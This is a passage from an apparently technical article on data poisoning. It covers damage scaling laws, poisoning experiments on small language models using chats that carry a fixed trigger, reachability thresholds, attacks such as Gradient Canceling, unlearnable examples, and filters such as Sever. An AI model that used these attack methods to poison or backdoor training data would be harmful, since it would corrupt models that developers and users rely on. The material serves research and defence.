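In both results, the damage levels off at a fixed value as the dataset grows, provided the flawed share stays the same. The quadratic law therefore implies that a small share of poison does little harm, but it gives no reason to expect that harm to disappear in larger training runs.

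### What happens when training stops early

The derivation holds only if the clean gradient is zero when training ends. Developers of large language models usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, and even a small departure from the minimum matters.

If training in the mean-estimation example had stopped at 0.1 instead of 0, poison that moved the estimate by 0.02, to 0.12, would have raised the average loss by ½(0.12² − 0.1²) = 0.0022, 11 times the increase in the original example. If training had stopped at −0.1, the same poison would have lowered the loss by 0.0018. Away from the minimum, the first-order term is not zero, and it can have either sign.

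A fully trained model has the same problem because, in a finite sample, the test data always differ a little from the training data. The parameters that minimise the training loss therefore don't quite minimise the test loss.

### Tests on language models

In September 2026, a group of researchers proved that the quadratic law holds for a broad class of smooth problems, after their own experiments on language models had produced a different pattern. If the combined loss near θ₀ is a power series in the parameters and the poison rate λ, and the clean loss curves upward in every direction, then the position of the minimum and the excess risk are also power series in λ. The constant and linear terms of the excess risk are zero, so its leading term is normally λ². An experiment that shows a fractional power such as λ^1.5 must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

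In the experiments that prompted this work, the researchers trained five models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The models had the same general design as OLMo, an open family of language models. The training text came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and ranged from 8.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest model to 39.9 billion for the largest.

The poisons were short chats in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger. In one version of the attack, the assistant replied with random characters, and in the other, with a French translation of English text. The researchers inserted these chats at random places and measured the poison rate in tokens. Every 500 steps, they compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a clean model of the same size, trained for the same number of tokens on the same schedule. Perplexity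 is the exponential of the average loss, so a 1% rise in perplexity means the loss rose by about 0.01.

The relative rise in perplexity fitted a power law, Cλᵃ, where λ is the amount of poison and the exponent a was not a whole number. The exponent started near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones. When a is near 1, halving the poison only halves the damage. The size of the damage also depends on C, so it can be small even when a is near 1.

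An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-sized language models (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with random tokens. 5% noise raised the loss on clean text by 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. The damage was small, but it grew about fivefold when the noise grew fourfold. Under a quadratic law it would have grown sixteenfold, and rounding in the reported figures can't explain the difference.

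This is partly because, with a fixed number of training steps, each step on noise replaces a step on clean text, and the resulting harm is roughly proportional to the noise rate. When Ru and colleagues compared models that had taken the same number of steps on clean text, the gap in loss shrank. The 2026 runs matched total tokens, so their poisoned models were also trained on less clean text than the comparison models. This may have pulled the measured exponents towards 1.

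Another explanation from Ru and colleagues for the small damage is that random tokens almost never form a sequence that occurs in real text, so a flexible model can learn to treat the noise and real text separately. In terms of the formula, the change that fits the noise hardly affects predictions on clean text. The same reasoning could apply to poisons that always carry a trigger, so both sets of experiments may be poor evidence of how much damage is done by poison that closely resembles clean text.

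### How heavy tails could change the exponent

The September 2026 researchers attribute the fractional exponent to heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In their simplified model, the share of examples larger than t times the minimum size is t^(−q), so a smaller q means heavier tails. With q = 2, 1% of the examples are more than ten times the minimum size.

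The learner fits a linear rule with P parameters to D examples, each of which carries information about only one parameter. To limit the effect of extreme examples, the learner caps their contribution at τ. A low cap distorts what the learner gets from genuine extreme examples, but a high cap leaves more room for poison. The attacker uses all of that room by making the error in each poisoned label proportional to τ. The poisoned examples always stay under the cap, so they are inconspicuous by this standard. At each poison rate, the learner chooses the cap that minimizes total error.

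The result depends on how much data there is for each parameter. If there is plenty, each parameter depends on many clean examples and a proportionate number of poisoned ones. Averaging dilutes the poison, so every parameter moves by an amount proportional to λτ. With constants A and B, the total damage is proportional to

(Aτ^(1−q) + Bλτ)²

where the first term comes from capping clean examples. The best cap makes the two terms similar in size, and the damage is then proportional to λ^(2−2/q).

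If data are scarce, each parameter depends on only a few examples. Most parameters receive no poison at all. A share proportional to λ receive a poisoned example, and there isn't enough clean data to dilute it, so they move by an amount proportional to τ. Squaring that movement and averaging over all the parameters gives a damage of

Kτ^(−q) + Cλτ²

where K and C are again constants. The poison rate now determines how many parameters the poison hits, not how far each one moves, so λ is no longer squared. With the best cap, the damage is proportional to λ^(q/(q+2)).

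The table shows how much the damage falls in each case when the poison rate falls by a factor of 100:

| Tail exponent q | Plentiful data: exponent of λ | Damage falls by a factor of | Scarce data: exponent of λ | Damage falls by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.67 | about 22 |
| Very large (light tails) | 2 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

With plentiful data and light tails, the quadratic law holds again. The researchers' simulations matched both formulas for q from 1.5 to 4. The formulas measure damage against a clean model with no cap, so they also count the harm done when the learner caps clean examples as a precaution.

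For a model and dataset of fixed size, the researchers expect the plentiful-data law to apply only while the poison rate is at least about as large as P/D. At lower rates, most parameters receive no poison, and the other exponent applies. If an experiment at a 1% poison rate gives an exponent of 1.5, for instance, extrapolating the fitted curve to 0.001% could greatly underestimate the damage.

### From the simplified model to real training

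Language model training doesn't cap examples in this way, but the researchers argue that stopping training has a similar effect. Training quickly adjusts the parameters in directions where the loss is steeply curved and takes much longer in flat directions, so stopping leaves the flattest directions largely unlearned. These are the directions in which H⁻¹ is largest and poison can move the model furthest. Longer training therefore reduces the error from unfinished learning but gives the poison more effect, much as a higher cap does.

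This produces a fractional exponent only if the model has many nearly flat directions. The researchers examined a model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens, and found that the share of directions with curvature below a small value x was roughly proportional to x^0.3. Under their simplest assumptions, the exponent for damage is 2 − 2/(2 + α), where α is the measured power, 0.3. This gives an exponent of about 1.13.

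That figure depends on training stopping at about the time the two sources of error balance, and on further assumptions about how the poison and the unlearned part of the task are spread across the flat directions. It therefore shouldn't count as a confirmed prediction. The researchers present their account as a plausible mechanism, not a complete explanation.

The analysis also treats the loss late in training as a quadratic function. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) tests approximations of this kind. Its experiments start from checkpoints saved at every 10% of pretraining and continue each run on a local approximation of the loss. From the middle of training onward, the approximations predicted the true fall in loss to within 10% for a stretch of roughly 5% to 10% of the run, but early in training they diverged quickly. Poison spread through a dataset acts from the first step,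 so a local analysis can describe only its effect in the final stretch.

### What the argument leaves out

The formulas hold when Δ is small, but Δ can be large even when λ is small. Poisons at 100 moved the estimated mean by a full standard deviation at a rate of only 1%. The formula was still exact in that case because squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. In most models, the curvature changes as the parameters move, and the poisons also add curvature. At high poison rates, ½λ²gᵀH⁻¹g can be too high or too low, so we can't use it to determine how much poison an attacker needs to ruin a model.

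The derivation also follows a single minimum as the poison shifts it. Neural networks have many minima, and a little poison early in training could in principle send the model towards a different one, in which case the resulting change need not shrink in proportion to λ or λ². Koh and Liang found that influence functions still gave useful estimates for a convolutional network, but they restarted training from the parameters they already had, so their test was unlikely to reveal a jump to a distant minimum.

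The quadratic law applies to loss, whereas accuracy can rise or fall in proportion to λ. Suppose poison moves the boundary between two classes a short distance. The model now gets some inputs right that it used to get wrong, and others wrong that it used to get right. These changes cancel to first order only if the two classes are equally common at the boundary, and minimising the loss doesn't ensure that. The change in accuracy is still limited, because only inputs that the boundary passes over can be classified differently. If they make up 0.5% of the test set, accuracy can't fall by more than 0.5 percentage points.

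Ru and colleagues found that a language model's loss can be a poor guide to its accuracy on other tasks. They tested their models on four text classification tasks by training a simple linear classifier on each model's features. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% random noise, even though the second had a higher loss. Training with 5% noise drawn from a narrower range of tokens gave a lower loss than 5% ordinary noise, but accuracy was also lower, at 69.8% compared with 71.1%. This drop disappeared when they used a small neural network as the classifier, so it may be due more to the linear classifier than to the noise.

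## How much poison does widespread damage take?

To find out how much poison it takes to ruin a model, we can work backwards from a set of bad parameters and ask whether any poison could make ordinary training stop there. Lu and colleagues call parameters "poisoning reachable" if some poison could do this.

### The condition for reaching a bad model

Training can stop only where the gradient of the combined loss is zero. Let w be the bad parameters (the target), g₀(w) the average gradient of the clean examples at w, and g_P(w) the average gradient of the poisons there. At a poison rate λ, the target is reachable only if

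(1 − λ)g₀(w) + λg_P(w) = 0

Dividing by 1 − λ gives the same condition in terms of the poison ratio ε:

g₀(w) + εg_P(w) = 0

The poisons have to cancel the clean examples' gradient, g₀, which is close to zero at a good model but large at a bad one. If there are 3% as many poisons as clean examples, the poisons' average gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the clean examples' average gradient. This is possible only if a single example can have a gradient that large at w.

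Unlike the quadratic law, this condition is exact, even for large shifts. If no set of poisons satisfies it, no attack can reach w exactly. Satisfying it doesn't guarantee that training will reach w, because a neural network's gradient can be zero at many points and training may stop at a different one.

### Why least squares has no threshold

In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the clean numbers average 0. Suppose the attacker wants the estimate to be 5. The clean gradient at that point is 5, and a poison with value v has a gradient of 5 − v, so the two cancel when

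v = 5 + 5/ε

The poisons must have a value of 10 at a ratio of 100%, 55 at 10%, and 505 at 1%, and some value works no matter how few poisons there are.

The same is true of linear regression with squared loss. An example's gradient is (wᵀx − y)x, which grows without limit as the label y moves away from the prediction wᵀx. An attacker who can choose any numbers can therefore reach any target at any ratio above zero. When Lu and colleagues tried this on two-dimensional data, their attack reached the target at every ratio, but when there were fewer poisons, they lay further from the clean data and so looked less ordinary.

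### Why logistic regression has one

In two-class logistic regression, give each label y the value +1 or −1. The margin m = y wᵀx is positive when the target model agrees with the example's label and negative when it disagrees. The example's gradient is −yx/(1 + eᵐ). Taking the dot product with w gives the part of the gradient that acts along the target's own parameters:

w · gradient = −m/(1 + eᵐ)

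If the target model misclassifies a clean example, the example's margin is negative, so this quantity is positive, and it grows with the model's confidence in the wrong label. To cancel it, a poison needs a negative value and so a positive margin, which means the target model must predict the poison's label.

Such a poison can pull only so hard. Increasing m makes the numerator larger, but it makes 1 + eᵐ grow even faster, because an example that the model already fits well has almost no gradient. The ratio m/(1 + eᵐ) peaks at about 0.28, when m is about 1.28. No input can exceed that, however extreme it is. The poison ratio must therefore be at least

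τ = w · g₀(w) / 0.28

or zero if that number is negative. Lu and colleagues prove that for two-class linear models this ratio is also sufficient, provided that w · g₀(w) isn't zero and the attacker can use any input.

A model with a single weight shows what the threshold means. Suppose half the clean examples have the input +1 and a positive label, and the other half have −1 and a negative label. Any negative weight then misclassifies every clean example. The last column gives the lowest ratio if the poisons' inputs must stay between −1 and +1, like the clean ones:

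| Target weight | Probability given to the right label | Lowest ratio, any input | Size of the best poison's input | Lowest ratio, inputs in the clean range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% | 633% | 0.64 | 633% |
| −1 | 27% | 263% | 1.28 | 272% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 19% | 12.8 | 111% |

All three targets have 0% accuracy. The least confident one needs the least poison, but only if the poisons' inputs are about 13 times as large as the largest clean input, which a simple range check would detect. If the poisons' inputs stay within the range of the clean inputs, the attacker needs more poisons than there are clean examples, whichever negative weight they aim for.

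More generally, any rule about what poisons may look like limits the gradients the attacker can produce. The threshold τ is still a minimum, but the attacker may need a higher ratio. If the rule is strict enough, the attacker can't reach some targets at any ratio.

Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on 200 points in two dimensions, using several target models that all had an accuracy of 0%. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the poisoning ratio reached the threshold for the chosen target.

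The threshold measures how hard it is to reach particular parameters, which can differ from how hard it is to do damage. In another of their examples, with three training points, doubling the clean model's weights takes a poison ratio of about 67% but changes no predictions.

### What attacks have achieved at a 3% ratio

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, introduced an attack called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). Many previous indiscriminate attacks optimised poisons one at a time, which was too slow for a full dataset. TGDA trains a second neural network, the generator, to turn clean images into poisons with the same labels. The generator first learns to reproduce clean images. The attacker then alternates between adjusting the generator to raise the victim's loss on held-out images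 and training the victim on the mixture of clean and poisoned images. This is still bilevel optimisation, but it changes all the poisons together.

On the full MNIST training set, TGDA lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues lowered it by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours to compute, compared with 75 hours for TGDA. Flipping labels lowered it by 0.01 points at a 3% poisoning ratio and by 0.07 points at 100%.

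In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, poisons that looked more like real digits did more damage, contrary to the usual trade-off. Skipping the step in which the generator learns to reproduce clean images made the poisons look less realistic and reduced the damage from 1.11 points to 0.41, perhaps because the generator had a worse starting point.

The 2023 attack, Gradient Canceling, uses the reachability condition directly. The attacker first creates a target by overwriting the parameters of a clean model, moving them in a direction that raises the loss. An outsider couldn't do this to the victim's own model, but the altered copy shows what to aim for. The attacker then adjusts the inputs of the poisons, which start as random clean images, to make

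½‖g₀(w) + εg_P(w)‖²

as small as possible. Because w stays fixed, there is no need to retrain the victim during the search.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method cost after the victim retrained from scratch. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are standard image networks, and TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the predicted ratio for reaching the overwritten model:

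| Victim | TGDA, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Overwriting the parameters | Predicted ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 70.87 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 | 129% |
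| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 | 108% |

Earlier attacks were weak partly because they were poorly optimised. At the same 3% ratio, Gradient Canceling did almost nine times as much damage as TGDA to the MNIST network and about two and a half times as much to ResNet-18. When Lu and colleagues halved the target's parameters, which made the target less confident, Gradient Canceling's damage to the MNIST network rose from 9.55 points to 12.03.

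Some of the weakness is intrinsic. Below the predicted poisoning ratio, Gradient Canceling could not bring the combined gradient to zero, so it never reached the overwritten model. At the predicted ratio it came close, and accuracy fell by 23.77 points for the MNIST network and 19.98 points for ResNet-18.

The predicted ratios come from the formula for two classes, which matched the experiments better than the formula for many classes. The limit that Lu and colleagues prove for ten classes is about a quarter as high, roughly 25% for the MNIST network and 33% for ResNet-18, but still far above 3%.

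The limit also applies to only one target at a time. Poisons that cancel only part of the clean gradient can still lead training to a bad model other than the chosen one. At a 10% ratio, far below the predicted 98%, Gradient Canceling lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 20.10 points, about four fifths of the damage from overwriting. Proving that a 3% ratio can't lower accuracy by 24.78 points would require ruling out every model with accuracy that low, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may not be computationally feasible.

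Much of the damage also depended on poisons with pixel values outside the range of the clean images. At a 3% ratio, clipping them to that range reduced the damage to the MNIST network from 9.55 points to 5.87, before any filtering. Even at a 100% ratio, the clipped poisons did 13.32 points of damage, less than the unclipped ones did at 10%.

Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the clean training data and the type of model. A wrong guess about the model can make the attack much less effective. TGDA poisons made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points, though poisons made for the convolutional network worked well on the other two models Lu and colleagues tried.

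### Altering the whole dataset

At a 3% ratio, it hardly matters whether the attacker adds poisons or replaces random clean images with them. Replacement raised the damage to the MNIST network from 9.55 points to 9.62. But at a poison rate of 100%, no clean images remain, so g₀ drops out of the reachability condition. The poisons then have nothing to cancel and only have to fit a bad model.

Researchers study poisoning every training example mainly as a way to protect data. People who publish photographs could alter all of them slightly so that a company that collects them can't train a useful model. These altered images are called unlearnable examples. The changes usually shift each pixel by no more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, which people generally can't see.

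*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma et al., 2021) adds noise that makes training images too easy to learn from. The method alternates between training a network and adjusting the noise on each image to lower the network's loss. The noise becomes a shortcut to the label, so a network trained on the images learns the noise instead of the objects. A ResNet-18 trained on altered CIFAR-10 images classified 19.93% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

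*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) alters each training image to raise the loss of a network already trained on clean images, while keeping the original label. Training on these altered images reduced a new ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than random guessing. In an ImageNet version that pushed every image in a class towards the same wrong class, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%.

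A network can do worse than guessing because it learns a consistent mistake from the altered images. Suppose a photograph of a dog acquires faint features that networks associate with cats, but keeps the label "dog". A network trained on many such images learns that cat features mean "dog", and then labels clean photographs of cats as dogs. To test this explanation, Fowl and colleagues gave the altered images the labels the original network assigned to them, such as "cat" for the altered dog. Training on the relabeled images raised accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.69%.

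Huang and colleagues had found that giving each image its own loss-raising noise did not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues used 250 optimisation steps per image instead of 20, which may explain why the results differed.

Making the changes fainter weakens the attack. When changes were limited to 4 brightness levels instead of 8, the ResNet-18 in Fowl and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test still reached 40.14% accuracy. The attacker's goal and the victim model were the same in both tests, so this is direct evidence of a trade-off between stealth and damage, even when the attacker controls all the data.

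### How clean data undoes the damage

The effect fades quickly when some of the training images are clean. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on a mixture, and after training on the mixture's clean images alone:

| Share of images altered | Huang and colleagues: mixture | Clean part alone | Fowl and colleagues: mixture | Clean part alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
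| 100% | 19.93% | – | 6.25% | – |
| 90% | – | – | 85.34% | 82.30% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% | 88.23% | 87.90% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.20% | 92.48% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% | – | – |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| 0% | 94.95% | – | 94.56% | – |

When 10% of the images are clean, accuracy recovers from 6.25% to 85.34%. The developer mainly loses the benefit of the altered images, ending up with about the same accuracy as if they had discarded them. In most comparisons, keeping the altered images raised accuracy slightly. The largest drop that Fowl and colleagues measured relative to discarding them was 1.6 percentage points, on ImageNet with half the images altered.

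The reachability condition suggests why. At the bad model, the altered images already have a very low loss, so their gradients are close to zero. The clean images have a high loss there, which produces large gradients that move training towards a better model. The altered images do little to offset these gradients, even when the clean share is small, and training can find parameters that fit both kinds of image.

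For the same reason, unlearnable examples make poor poisons for an attacker with access to little of the training data. Lu and colleagues added images made with Huang and colleagues' method to clean CIFAR-10 data at a 3% ratio. ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 0.19 points, compared with 0.16 for label flipping and 5.54 for TGDA.

The damage depends on how much clean data the developer has for the affected task. When Huang and colleagues altered every training image of birds and nothing else, the network failed on birds but still recognised the other classes. In a face recognition test, they altered all the photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. This was a tiny share of the dataset, but it left the developer with no clean photographs of those people. The system then recognised the 50 people in clean photographs only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. With Fowl and colleagues'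 method, it recognised them only 8% of the time.

Even this protection was incomplete. The model had learned useful facial features from everyone else, so it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same person from the group of 50.

### Can a developer notice the changes?

Unlearnable examples are hard to see, but a developer can easily measure the damage with a trusted clean test set. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that classified 99.99% of its altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean originals. A developer whose test images came from the same altered source might not see this gap.

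Whether statistical tests can find the altered images depends on the method. Huang and colleagues also tried adding one noise pattern to every image in a class, which lowered accuracy further, to 16.42%, but they warn that a shared pattern may be easier to expose than separate noise for each image. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) notes that many studies have detected backdoors and indiscriminate attacks, but that the detection methods differ greatly between attacks and often lack guarantees.

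Zhu and colleagues therefore propose that people who publish altered data should also add a faint watermark. To detect it, an authorised user multiplies each pixel value by the matching number in a secret key and adds up the results. Watermarked images give a higher total. This helps authorised users, but it doesn't help a developer find poison from an attacker who doesn't want to disclose it.

A developer can also weaken the poison's effect without identifying the altered images. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly makes the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the network to classify the result correctly, so the network learns to ignore faint patterns. In Fowl and colleagues' tests on fully altered CIFAR-10 data, adversarial training raised accuracy to 83%, while simpler measures such as blurring the images left it below 25%. Huang and colleagues reached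 85% with adversarial training.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for one ImageNet network. Attackers can also prepare for it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) presents noise that keeps the loss low even after adversarial training alters the images, so the network again has little to learn from them.

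## Why are damaging poisons easier to catch?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to find and delete the poisons. This is easiest when a few poisons do serious damage. A few examples can change a model substantially only if each has a large gradient, and an example with a large gradient usually has unusual features, a wrong label or a high loss.

As the logistic regression example showed, an attacker who wants a larger gradient has to make the input more extreme or choose a label that the model gives a low probability. A filter can catch extreme inputs by measuring distances and improbable labels by measuring the loss. In a neural network, the filter may have to compare features instead of pixels, as with the altered photographs of dogs and fish.

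### Why the gradients also have to agree

To change the model much, the poisons' gradients have to point roughly the same way, because even large gradients mostly cancel out when their directions are random. This shared direction makes the poisons easier to detect as a group.

Suppose the clean gradients have mean 0 and variance σ² along some direction, and poisons that make up a fraction λ of the data shift the mean of all the gradients by s. The poisoned gradients must then average about s/λ, which adds about s²/λ to the overall variance along that direction.

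Suppose clean gradients have mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, and an attacker wants to shift the average gradient by s = 0.2. If 10% of the examples are poisoned, the poisons' gradients must average about 2, which is not unusual for a clean example, and the total variance rises from 1 to about 1.3. If only 1% are poisoned, the poisons' gradients must average about 20 and the variance rises to about 5, so the same shift is easier to detect when fewer poisons produce it.

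This also limits how much damage an attacker can do unnoticed. If a filter keeps the variance close to σ² in every direction, the remaining poisons can shift the average gradient only by an amount proportional to σ√λ.

### What the filters measure

Koh and colleagues similarly justify filtering on the grounds that data resembling the clean data won't change the model much, so an attacker has to use examples that differ from the clean data. They describe the first four rules below. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced the fifth.

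| What the filter measures | What it catches | What can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the class centre | Inputs that are extreme overall | In high dimensions, inputs that are extreme in only a few directions |
| Distance from the class centre along the line between the two centres | Inputs far from their own class in the direction that separates the classes | Inputs that are extreme in other directions |
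| Training loss | Labels that the trained model fits badly | Poisons that the model has learned to fit |
| Distance to the nearest neighbours | Isolated examples | Poisons close to one another |
| Gradient along the dominant direction | Large gradients that agree | Poisons with almost no gradient at the current model |

Distance from the class centre becomes a weak test for poison when there are many features. If 5,000 features each have a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example lies about √5,000, or 71, from the centre. An attacker can place poison 71 standard deviations out in a single direction, and it will be no further from the centre than a typical clean example. At a poison rate of 1.4%, such poisons would shift the average by about one standard deviation. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the share of poison simple outlier removal can tolerate therefore shrinks in proportion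 to 1/√d, where d is the number of features.

The second rule, which Koh and colleagues call the slab defence, measures distance only along the line between the class centres. In a spam filter, a word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail would not affect this distance. The rule prevents an attacker from using up the allowed distance on one class-related direction while looking average elsewhere, but the attacker can still use extreme values in the directions that the rule ignores.

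To measure the loss, the defender trains a model on all the data, including any poison. The loss can expose flipped labels that the model has failed to learn. But if the attack has worked, the model may fit the poisons well. Diakonikolas and colleagues confirmed in experiments that coordinated poisons often have a lower loss than the real data.

The neighbour rule in Koh and colleagues' tests measures the distance to an example's fifth-nearest neighbour and, unlike Deep k-NN, doesn't compare labels. Related methods still work well against some attacks. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) uses one to discard the 10% of examples that stand out most from their neighbours in a poisoned collection of captioned images. After retraining, most of the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was not significantly lower. Most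 of the poisoned examples in these tests were easy to separate from the clean ones.

### Looking for a dominant direction

Sever uses the fact that harmful gradients have to point in similar directions. The defender trains a model on all the data, computes each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtracts the average gradient. The defender then finds the direction in which the resulting gradients vary most and scores each example by the square of its gradient's component along that direction. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats the process.

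Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a limit similar to the one derived above. If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, the average clean gradient at the final model is at most proportional to σ√λ, regardless of the number of parameters. When the loss curves upward in every direction, the excess risk is at most proportional to λσ² divided by the curvature.

This limit falls in proportion to λ, whereas damage under the quadratic law falls in proportion to λ². The two differ because the quadratic law keeps the poisons' average gradient g fixed as their number falls. Under a filter that limits variance, an attacker with fewer poisons can make each one more extreme, so g can grow to about σ/√λ. Substituting this into λ²g² gives λσ², which agrees with the limit.

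The proof assumes that the clean gradients are not too heavy-tailed. If clean data vary a lot in a few directions, poisons can go undetected in those directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that such data are common in practice, although they did not have this problem with their own datasets.

The Sever filter was tested on 4,137 emails from the Enron spam collection, using 96 versions of an attack by Koh and colleagues. At a poison ratio of 1%, the worst attack against Sever raised the error from 3% to 7.3%. For six alternatives, including no filter, the worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. One alternative measured how far each gradient was from the average but ignored its direction. It used almost the same information as Sever, so its weaker result suggests that agreement between gradients matters as well as their size.

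At a poisoning ratio of 3%, the error with Sever reached as much as 13.5%. After the first round of training, the model classified some poisons correctly and they had no gradient, so Sever could not find them. Once the defender removed other poisons and retrained, the model misclassified the hidden ones and Sever gave them high scores. In a test of 48 attacks, two rounds of removal kept the error at or below 7% for 42 of them. A third round brought the error for the other six down to at most 7.4%.

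The researchers also devised an attack on linear regression whose poisons had normal scores under all the alternative filters. On a drug discovery dataset with a 10% poison ratio, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever, 1.51 to 2.33 with the alternatives, and 1.23 without poison. Most of the alternatives did worse than no filtering because they removed mainly clean examples, which made the poisons a larger share of the remaining data.

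### Bounding the damage from inside a filter

Testing a filter on known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculate an approximate limit on the damage from any set of poisons inside the filter's feasible set. For a poison ratio ε and any parameters θ, let

U(θ) = (average clean loss at θ) + ε × (highest loss at θ of any example in the feasible set)

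For any parameters θ, the total loss on the clean data and the poisons is at most U(θ), whatever poisons the attacker chooses. Training minimises this total, so the trained model's total is also at most U(θ). Its clean loss is part of that total, so it can't exceed U(θ) either. The defender looks for the θ with the lowest U(θ), and that value is the certificate.

Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.03, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 0.2. At a poison ratio of 30%, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Steinhardt and colleagues train support vector machines with the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so a model with an average clean loss of 0.09 misclassifies at most 9% of the clean examples.

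The calculation also produces an attack. It alternates between finding the feasible example with the highest loss and updating the model to fit that example better. The examples it finds serve as poisons. If the damage they do is close to the certificate, no attack inside the feasible set can do much more.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealised filter that knows the true class centres. It combines the first two rules in the table, so an example has to be close enough to its class centre both overall and along the line between the centres. They then estimated the centres from the poisoned data, as a real defender might have to:

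| Task | Poison ratio | Error without poison | Highest error, idealised filter | Certified limit, idealised filter | Error with centres estimated from poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit 1 or 7 | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dog or fish | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 10% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 3% | 12% | 23% | Well above the attack | Not tested |

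With the idealised filter, the two image tasks were hard to attack because the classes were far apart compared with the region the filter allowed. The IMDB reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of which had little to do with whether the review was positive. These words added dimensions that enlarged the allowed region without separating the classes any better, which gave the attacker more room for harmful examples. At a poison ratio of only 3%, the attack nearly doubled the error, even though the filter knew the class centres perfectly and every poison looked ordinary on both of its measures.

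Estimating the centres from poisoned data gave the attacker another way to get past the filter. On the digit task, nearly all of the poison sat at one point. This pulled the class average towards that point and rotated the line between the centres, so the filter accepted points far outside the original feasible set. The attack needed a lot of poison, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the image tasks were safe at poison ratios of up to 5%.

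The certificate assumes that the clean training data is a good guide to the test data and that the filter does not delete clean examples that matter to the model. The loss must also be convex, meaning its graph curves upward or is flat, so the result does not cover neural networks. For the idealised filter, the certificate also assumes that poison cannot change the feasible set. The defender needs the clean data to calculate the certificate. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to assess a filter on known datasets during development, not to guarantee the safety of a deployed system.

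Some later certificates don't depend on a filter. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents one that bounds how much poisoning can affect the training process. The certificate is sound, so the bound holds whenever its assumptions do, but it is potentially incomplete, so the method may fail to certify a safe model.

### What happens when poisons stay in the normal range

Lu and colleagues tested Sever against Gradient Canceling, with and without clipping the poisons' pixel values to the clean range. The table shows the loss of accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points, at a poison ratio of 3%:

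| Victim | Poisons | Without Sever | With Sever | Share of damage that Sever removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Unclipped | 22.79 | 12.81 | 44% |
| Logistic regression | Clipped | 11.28 | 9.66 | 14% |
| Convolutional network | Unclipped | 9.55 | 5.55 | 42% |
| Convolutional network | Clipped | 5.87 | 4.36 | 26% |

For logistic regression, clipping halved the raw damage and made the Sever filter much less useful. The most harmful poisons were also the easiest for Sever to detect. However, the unclipped poisons still did more damage after filtering, so an attacker who faced only Sever would have no reason to clip them. The attacker would have a reason if the developer also rejected impossible pixel values, a simple check that requires no knowledge of the attack.

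More poison made Sever less effective. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, it reduced the damage to logistic regression only from 63.83 points to 59.79. This fits the earlier calculation that more poisons can produce the same shift with less extreme gradients. The individual examples in a larger attack can be harder to pick out, even though the attack as a whole may be easier to notice by counting examples.

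Two other defences did much worse. Removing the examples with the greatest influence on the model, or training on randomly altered copies of the data, recovered less than one percentage point on each of the three MNIST models at a 3% ratio. Sever also had some advantage in these tests because Lu and colleagues set the number of examples it removed to match the amount of poison, but they had not designed the attack to evade it.

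### Is effective poisoning provably detectable?

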